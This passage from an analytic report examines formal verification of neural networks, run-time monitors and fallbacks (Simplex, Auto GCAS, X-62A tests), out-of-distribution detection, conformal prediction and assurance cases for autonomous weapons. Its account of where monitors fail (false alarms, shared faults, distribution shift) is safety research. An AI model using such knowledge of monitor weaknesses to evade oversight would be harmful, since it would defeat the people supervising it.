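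Case splitting can take a huge amount of computation. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a verifier can skip most of the combinations. If the bounds imply that a unit stays on, or stays off, over the whole range of inputs, the verifier doesn't have to split it. A narrower range leaves fewer units to split, so it is much easier to prove something about small changes to one image than about all images.

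A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving both ranges at 0.5 gives four smaller boxes, and the simple bounds are then enough to prove that *y* is at least 0.8 in each. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for one that takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs. Splitting inputs therefore suits networks that receive a few measurements, while verifiers for image networks usually split the units.

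### Rules for avoiding collisions

The first well-known proofs about networks with a practical use concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its design used a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

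Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex lets some ReLUs temporarily violate the max(0, *z*) rule while it looks for values that satisfy the other constraints, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Often, once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

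The researchers checked ten properties. They proved for all 42 networks tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, they proved in about 110 hours of computing that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but they ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault that the developers could correct by retraining the network.

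One result shows that a specification can be wrong even when all its terms are numbers. The researchers expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slower aircraft. The solver correctly showed that 35 of 36 networks broke this rule, but people had to decide whether the rule was what they wanted. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

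Progress since then has been rapid. In the 2026 verification competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The problems included a property on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017.

### Following bounds through large networks

Most leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which calculates bounds layer by layer while keeping track of how the units depend on one another. Where a ReLU might be on or off, the verifier replaces its bent graph with two straight lines, one that never goes below the graph and one that never goes above it. In the small example, let *d* be *x*₁ − *x*₂. The upper lines are

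*h*₁ ≤ (0.2 + *d*)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (0.2 − *d*)/2

When the verifier adds them, *d* cancels out and *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 0.2. This proves, without any splitting, that *y* is at least 0.8. The simple bounds were looser because they did not use the fact that both units depend on the same difference.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true graphs add up, so the verifier still has to split some units into cases. The program α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, then works through many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

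It came first in the 2026 competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The competition compared 13 programs on 30 sets of problems. A year earlier there had been 8 teams and 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That average is a poor guide to image recognition, because almost a third of the problems concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. Its results on individual sets vary widely:

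| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller for a simulated small drone | 275 | Stable flight within a stated region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
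| Vision transformers, small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of weights. The vision transformers are far smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of those problems unsettled. No program proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. For most of the signs, α,β-CROWN instead found a slightly altered picture that changed the network's answer.

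The competition also included a small object detector, which is closer to what a weapon would use because it finds objects as well as labelling them. The property to be proved was that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object after small changes to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the pictures measured only 52 by 52 pixels and the designers had simplified the detector to make it easier to verify.

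These proofs cover very small ranges. In the MetaRoom problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels that far in half a millionth of a second, so a proof of this kind covers almost none of the drone's approach to a target.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then make more mistakes. In one set of networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the best-verified one for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labelled 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that no such change would affect the correct label. For changes of up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Branches or netting over a vehicle change many pixels by far more than 3%, so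 a weapon's developers would give up a lot of accuracy for a guarantee that doesn't cover ordinary camouflage.

### Guarantees from random noise

Another method gives high confidence rather than certainty, but it works on much larger networks because it only needs to run the network many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, and the network labels each one. The most common label becomes the answer. If its majority is large, a small change to the original image cannot change the answer, because noisy copies of the original and altered images would be too similar.

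The largest change covered by the guarantee is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the winning label, which must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 93.3% becomes 1.5. *R* measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

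Suppose a first batch of noisy copies suggests the label "truck", and all 100 copies in a second batch also get that label. The arithmetic used for trials without a failure then gives 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 93.3%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, *R* is about 0.38. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this covers changing every value by about 0.1% of the brightness range, or a single value by 38%. A sticker or a net would usually change the picture by much more than this.

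Cohen and colleagues' method gave the correct label, with a guarantee for changes of size 0.5, on 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Each guarantee was calculated from 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph. A drone's computer that processes 100 images a second would need almost 17 minutes to do this. With 100 copies it would need one second, but the guarantee would usually be weaker. In either case, the guarantee would cover only the label that wins the vote among the noisy copies, so the drone would have to use that vote to choose its targets and accept any accuracy lost to the noise.

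### Whether the proof applies to the real weapon

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the problems are a poor check on false proofs because their designers had removed most pictures for which a counterexample was easy to find. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other sets of problems.

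A verifier's errors are easier to catch if it writes out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for proofs from Marabou, another verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require checkable proofs.

The network in the proof can also differ from the one on the weapon. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but a real computer rounds each result. Rounding can matter when a score is very close to a limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 pieces of neural network code, with known correct answers, for testing verifiers that examine the code itself. Every compressed or retrained version of a network also needs a new proof.

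### The missing specification

Even with faster verifiers, somebody would still have to write down the conditions *P* and *Q*, which is the harder problem. This was fairly easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are measurements, so "another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of distance, angle and speed. Nobody can translate "the image shows a tank" into similar ranges of pixel values.

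Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Researchers therefore define a small region around each image they already have and prove that the network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, within it, a property called local robustness. Such a proof rules out some attempts to fool the network by changing pixels slightly, but it does not show that the output is correct. If a network labels a picture of a combine harvester as armour, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on all very similar pictures.

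Developers can specify several useful properties of a weapon without defining a tank or a civilian:

- **Small image changes.** The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a stated amount.
- **Flight limits.** The drone stays below a certain speed or keeps its flight stable. This requires a proof about the network and the aircraft together, because each command changes what the sensors measure next. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for such combined systems.
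- **Refusal outside an area.** The weapon does not fire if its estimated position is outside a stored boundary. Engineers can often prove this about a small separate component and leave the network out of the proof.
- **A type of signal.** A radar-hunting munition attacks only if the measured frequency and pulse pattern lie within stated ranges.

Each proof holds only if the measurements are correct. If jamming shifts a drone's estimated position, the drone can attack outside the permitted area without breaking its proven rule.

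Appearance alone cannot establish whether someone is a civilian or is surrendering. A man in ordinary clothes carrying a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer protecting his animals. International humanitarian law protects the farmer unless he takes a direct part in the fighting, which depends on what he is doing and why. Two identical pictures can therefore show people with different legal status, so no condition on the pixels of a single picture could classify both correctly. Video and other sensors would help, since a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands is probably surrendering. But a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his hands, and soldiers can surrender in many other ways.

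Proportionality is even harder. The Future of Life Institute argues that it can't simply be reduced to a formula, and quotes a US Air Force legal manual that calls it an "inherently subjective determination" to be made case by case.

Programmers can still write part of the law as rules. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* proposes a hybrid system that combines explicit legal tests with data-driven components such as neural networks. Engineers could prove that such a system never fires when a variable called "civilian" is true. But if a network sets that variable and misclassifies a civilian as a soldier, the system may fire without breaking the rule.

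### Attempts to get around it

One workaround uses a second network to generate the pictures. In a set of problems from the 2026 competition, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier handles only five inputs, and the property is easy to write down, because the estimate should be close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples in 12, and left one unsettled.

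*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly uses a learned representation of images to express rules such as turning right whenever the picture indicates a right turn. These methods improve on changing pixels one by one, because the ranges can correspond to something meaningful. But a proof about generated pictures covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce harvesters in dust, the proof does not cover them, and showing that it can produce everything a camera might see would mean solving the original problem.

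Engineers can also specify what the whole system should do without specifying the recogniser separately. *VERIFAI* (2019), which calls formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible", takes this approach with simulations. The simulator's programmers know which figures are civilians because they put them there, so they can check whether the simulated weapon attacks any. This finds failures, but it is testing, with the usual limits of simulation.

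*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead represents the recogniser by the probability of each output in each situation, then calculates how likely the whole system is to reach an unsafe state. Even an exact calculation can give the wrong answer if those probabilities are wrong. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) points out that methods of this kind often cannot prove that their model of a detector is cautious enough for the physical world.

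Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a weapon does not need to recognise civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand what the law requires and overlook how armed forces develop and use these weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) confirms that current weapons generally attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, although it warns that these restrictions are loosening.

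This is a good answer for a weapon that is used at sea or that targets radars, because commanders can replace the impossible specification with a much simpler one about signals, areas and times. It depends on them being right that no civilians are present. But Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can complete it when the weapon is activated. The answer also helps little with a drone that targets soldiers in a town.

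### When AI writes the proofs

Language models can now write very long proofs in languages such as Lean. A computer checks every step, so people do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This should make proofs about ordinary software much cheaper, including the software that enforces a weapon's area limit or handles its halt order. Engineers who once verified only a few hundred lines of a program because of the cost may be able to verify all of it.

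AI can also help people build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main part with no incorrect results.

The work needed to prove properties of the networks themselves may fall more slowly. In slides, Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network in a proof assistant such as Lean may crash the program, because even small networks can have tens of millions of weights. A specialised verifier can do most of the calculation and pass the result to the proof assistant, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. AI may find better ways to choose which cases to split, or design networks that need fewer cases.

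The specification is a separate problem because a computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls turning users' requirements into formal language a significant challenge for verification. AI can help with this too, but results so far are mixed. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates written descriptions of software problems into Lean to detect tests that conflict with the descriptions. Over six runs on 349 tasks with such conflicts, it detected 62% of them. In a sample of its wrong verdicts, 20% came from specifications that were incorrect or too narrow, and most of the rest came from matching the specification to the test.

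Those tasks were easier than defining a civilian, because the terms in the software and its description already had fairly exact meanings. An AI system could propose a long mathematical definition of how civilians look to a drone's camera, but people would still have to test that definition against real cases to find out whether it was right. Developers could instead use a large, accurate network as the definition and prove that the drone's smaller network always gives the same output. The proof would then also guarantee that the drone repeated the large network's mistakes, such as identifying a stretcher party as an infantry squad.

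## Monitors, fallbacks and the safety argument for a whole system

Nobody can yet prove that a recogniser identifies tanks correctly, but engineers can leave it unproved and surround it with simpler parts that they can check. Aircraft engineers call this run-time assurance. A common version, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

- An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
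- A run-time monitor repeatedly checks the system's state, such as its position and speed.
- A fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified. It performs a safe action, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
- A switching rule sets when the fallback takes over and when the advanced controller gets control back. Engineers have to design this rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains.

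The advanced controller proposes commands many times a second, and the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after each one. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This eases the problem of frequent updates, because a proof that the monitor keeps a drone inside its permitted area still holds after developers retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that people still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

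### Switching before it is too late

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that satisfy a safety limit now from states in which the system can keep satisfying it. For a given fallback, *Certified Control* (2021) calls the second group the recovery region. The system has to switch to the fallback at the edge of that region, which it reaches before the safety limit.

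Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 50 metres a second straight towards the boundary of its permitted area, and its fallback is a level turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ)

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. This gives about 255 metres. If the drone takes a second to react and roll into the turn, it covers another 50 metres, so the switch must happen at least 305 metres from the boundary. At 290 metres the drone is still inside its area, but it will cross the line whatever the fallback does.

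A tailwind of 15 metres a second would add about 150 metres to that distance. If the engineers left the wind out of their equations, their proof would be valid but would not apply to the real drone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The fallback starts too late if engineers draw the region too large, and keeps interrupting unnecessarily if they draw it too small.

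Designers must also decide when the fallback hands control back. If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the drone re-enters the region, the two may alternate rapidly at the edge. Designers can instead make the fallback keep control until a separate condition is met. On a weapon, the fallback could keep control until an operator has checked what went wrong.

### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

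In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the failure and given the right order, but could not fly the student's aircraft.

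Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the recovery. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports in *Auto GCAS* that the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since late 2014. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps are set to install such systems in their F/A-18s and admit that the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes.

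Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot indicated that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from the timing of these pull-ups that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

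A monitor can also fail along with the system it protects. On 6 May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. The fault soon disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The pilot was in cloud with conflicting instruments, could not tell which way was up, and ejected at 710 feet. Shared faults are a particular concern with learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors over several copies of the same one.

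Auto GCAS must stay inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which is sensible because a pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. But an unsupervised drone searching for vehicles must be unable to attack unless its monitor is working.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests autonomous flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI agents flew it 12 times in December 2022. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the design of the aircraft's safety trip system key to the pace of testing, because engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programme made 21 flights and changed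 over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots on board never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

This was a considerable achievement, but even 21 independent flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. The team relied on several layers of protection instead. It also tested whether the agents obeyed safety and weapons rules "in advance of formal verification methods", according to the programme update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

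A different set of flights tested a monitor directly. In September 2024, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, a human pilot on the X-62A deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area and acceleration. Their software doesn't switch abruptly but blends two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its recovery region and rises to 1 at the edge. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft completed all 14 test scenarios over five flights without crossing the altitude or area limits. It exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g because the software's equations simplified how the real aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. The same software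 could supervise an AI agent, but in these flights it supervised only a human pilot.

Testing has since moved closer to weapon use. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). A parallel programme tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

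The test conditions were much easier than combat. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of this kind, assumed daylight, preplanned scenarios, no enemy and a safety pilot ready to take over. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, argued in 2023 that in real air combat "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because the AI reacts so much faster. If he is right, a safety pilot can't provide protection in combat, so the automatic monitor has to provide it alone.

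### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can measure altitude or position, but it can't check whether an object is really a tank, because that would require a definition of a tank, which formal verification also lacks. Developers can instead monitor whether the input resembles the network's training data.

One way to detect unfamiliar images is to run the training images through the network and store the numbers that a late layer produces for each. For every new image, the monitor calculates how far the image's numbers are from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms.

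Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, which summarises how well it ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones across all thresholds. A detector in service uses only one threshold, so *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also reports the share of normal moments that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones. A perfect detector scores 0% on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores about 95%.

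Recent results vary greatly with the task. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the five best detectors for learned controllers had false-alarm rates of 13 to 22% at that setting. The best monitor in *TRIM* (2026), which watches a network that locates objects in three dimensions, had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half of the problems, 64% when it caught 90%, and 76% when it caught 95%. At 99%, every version tested was almost useless, with a false-alarm rate above 90%.

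Detectors are also vulnerable to distribution shift. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. With the threshold set to make the miss rate and false alarm rate equal, both were about 35% on video from the same collection, but 50% on video from other collections, which is no better than guessing. With thresholds that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the software raised a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames.

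None of these systems was a weapon, and a detector built for one narrow task might do better. But suppose a drone's monitor matched the best of these figures, catching 95% of wrong attacks and raising a false alarm on 13% of correct ones. If the drone proposes 1,000 attacks and one is wrong, the monitor will probably flag that one, along with about 130 correct ones. If an alarm makes the drone hold fire, the army might accept losing about an eighth of its attacks to prevent most of the wrong ones. If an alarm only alerts an operator, more than 99% of the alarms will be false, and the operator will soon learn to dismiss them.

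The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that objects attacked by mistake look unfamiliar. A harvester that the network confuses with a tank may produce almost the same internal numbers as a tank, in which case the monitor will raise no alarm.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. To get a 90% guarantee, developers can follow these steps:

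1. Take 99 labelled images that played no part in model training.
2. For each image, calculate an error, which is 1 minus the score that the network gives the correct label.
3. Sort the errors and call the 90th smallest *q*.
4. For a new image, keep every label with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.8, the set contains every label with a score of at least 0.2. An image with scores of 0.55 for "armour", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.15 for "harvester" then gets the set {armour, truck}. Developers could let a drone attack only when the set contains "armour" and nothing else.

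If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, which makes the method attractive for systems that nobody fully understands.

But the 90% is an average over all images from that source. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach it by covering familiar cases while systematically failing on unseen ones. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in the developers' images are harvesters, and the sets contain the right label for 94% of other vehicles but only 14% of harvesters. The average is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14%, or the promised 90%. If harvesters make up 40% of the vehicles during the harvest, the average falls to 62%, although each type of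 vehicle looks the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general effect, in which coverage drops when use includes more hard cases than the developers' data did.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of the sets containing only "armour" are right, because where real targets are very rare, most of those sets could belong to harmless vehicles.

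*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured how coverage changed on prediction tasks affected by COVID-19. Coverage was between 84% and 99.9% in validation, near the 90% target, but ranged from 12% to 100% on the later test data. A method that adjusts the threshold during use brought the average back up but made the sets much less informative. On a weapon, that would be the safer kind of error, since larger sets would make it hold fire more often. However, the method needs feedback on the right answers during use, and a drone may never get confirmation of what it hit.

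Developers can also collect new labelled images for each setting and recalculate *q*, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests. An army could do this between missions if analysts could label what its drones had seen, but this would not protect the first mission in a new place.

### What a weapon can fall back on

A weapon can usually fall back on holding fire, much as a ground vehicle can stop or a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. A separate, verified component between the recogniser and the release mechanism can block an attack if the target lies outside the permitted area, if the drone has used up its permitted attacks, or if the unfamiliarity monitor raises an alarm. The drone can then circle, fly home or wait for its operator. The army will miss some targets this way, and an enemy may learn to paint vehicles with patterns that trigger the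 alarm, but bystanders are usually safer.

A missile in flight can't hold fire, but it may be able to steer towards an empty spot or destroy itself while it still has room to do so. If a munition dives at 100 metres a second and needs 200 metres to turn far enough away from a house, it has no fallback in the last two seconds. Its camera also has the best view of the target in those two seconds, so the clearest evidence of a mistake can arrive too late to correct it.

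A ship under attack differs because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may destroy an airliner. Hobbs and colleagues observe that designers have to weigh false alarms against missed detections for each system. Lift doors that reopen unnecessarily are a small nuisance because people can take the stairs, while an unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS interrupts a mission. On the ship, either mistake can kill hundreds of people. A monitor can still block shots at objects that are too slow to be missiles, but in the remaining cases the ship lacks the reliably safe action that the Simplex architecture requires.

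### A sample assurance case

Monitors, tests, proofs and operator training each support part of the claim that people can regain control, and an assurance case combines them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety. A good assurance case also records the remaining doubts about each step of the argument.

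Here is a sketch of a safety argument that an operator can halt a supervised drone before it makes a second wrong attack. The drone is illustrative, and the operator's times come from the earlier example.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone waits at least 60 seconds between attacks | Proof about the timer software, tests of the release mechanism | The proof does not cover an electrical fault that releases a munition |
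| The operator notices a wrong attack within 20 seconds | 59 staged failures, all noticed in time | Operators in a test expect failures, and smoke may hide what the drone hit |
| The operator diagnoses it and decides to halt within another 19 seconds | The same trials | In battle the operator may be busy or fear blame for stopping |
| The halt order takes effect within 5 seconds | Flight tests | A munition already released will keep going |
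| The drone holds fire if it loses its link | Proof and jamming tests | An enemy might imitate the link |

The three delays add up to 44 seconds, which leaves 16 to spare. The second step is the weakest, because 59 trials can rule out only a miss rate of one in 20 or more, even for alert operators. The third step has much the same weakness. Simple jamming makes this drone stop, so the link is less of a worry than it might seem.

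Writing the argument down also shows how to improve the design. If the drone needed new permission after each attack, an operator's inattention would cause no further harm, although a careless operator could still approve a second wrong attack. The claim covers only one drone, and only wrong attacks after the first. If one operator supervised twenty drones with the same flaw, each could make a first wrong attack.

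### Published methods and military use

The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. In its six stages, developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the model training, verify the finished model, and check that it still meets the requirements once installed. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. In the harvester example, developers should use the second stage to identify which harmless vehicles the drone might meet, and the third to check whether the data include them.

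AMLAS can only organise evidence that people already have, so a complete set of AMLAS documents can omit harvesters if nobody thinks of them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error, stresses that such safety arguments mean little apart from the wider system and the setting in which people use it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes linking the safety case to measurements taken during use, so that confidence in the argument falls when the network becomes less certain. For a weapon, this would be only as reliable as the uncertainty measurements.

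Military interest in assurance cases is growing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it, and requires a plan that covers the system's whole life. The paper proposes this approach but doesn't report its use. Armed forces appear not to have published a complete assurance case for any autonomous weapon with a learned recogniser, so outsiders can't judge how good such cases are in practice.

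### Whether assurance cases mislead their authors

People who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The usual example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and BAE Systems had presented its part of the work as complete in 2004, although it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work suffered because those involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying.

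Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent challenge can counter this bias. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask people writing a case to look for reasons why each step might be false, and to record how they dealt with each reason. The column of doubts in the drone example is a simple version of this. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge, unlike a collection of test reports.

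The reply is right in principle, but the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Reviewers therefore need time, access to the system and an incentive to find faults. For the drone, they could run their own surprise trials, staging a wrong attack late in a long, uneventful shift to see whether the operator notices within 20 seconds.

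## How much assurance is enough, and who must provide it

Independent reviewers and surprise trials can remove some doubts in an assurance case, but never all of them. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept and who must show that a weapon stays within that limit. Who has to show this often determines whether the weapon is approved, because there is usually too little evidence to prove it either safe or dangerous.

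Suppose a drone should fail on no more than one mission in 1,000, and it has completed 300 test missions without a failure. A drone that fails once in 1,000 missions has a 74% chance of doing this, and one that fails five times as often still has a 22% chance. If the army has to prove that the drone is good enough, it can't use it yet, because 300 missions without a failure rule out only failure rates of about one in 100 or more. If critics have to prove that the drone is too dangerous, the army can use it now, because the critics have no failure to cite.

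### Whether accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see directly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix one department's mistake before it affects the others. A nuclear power plant is both. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

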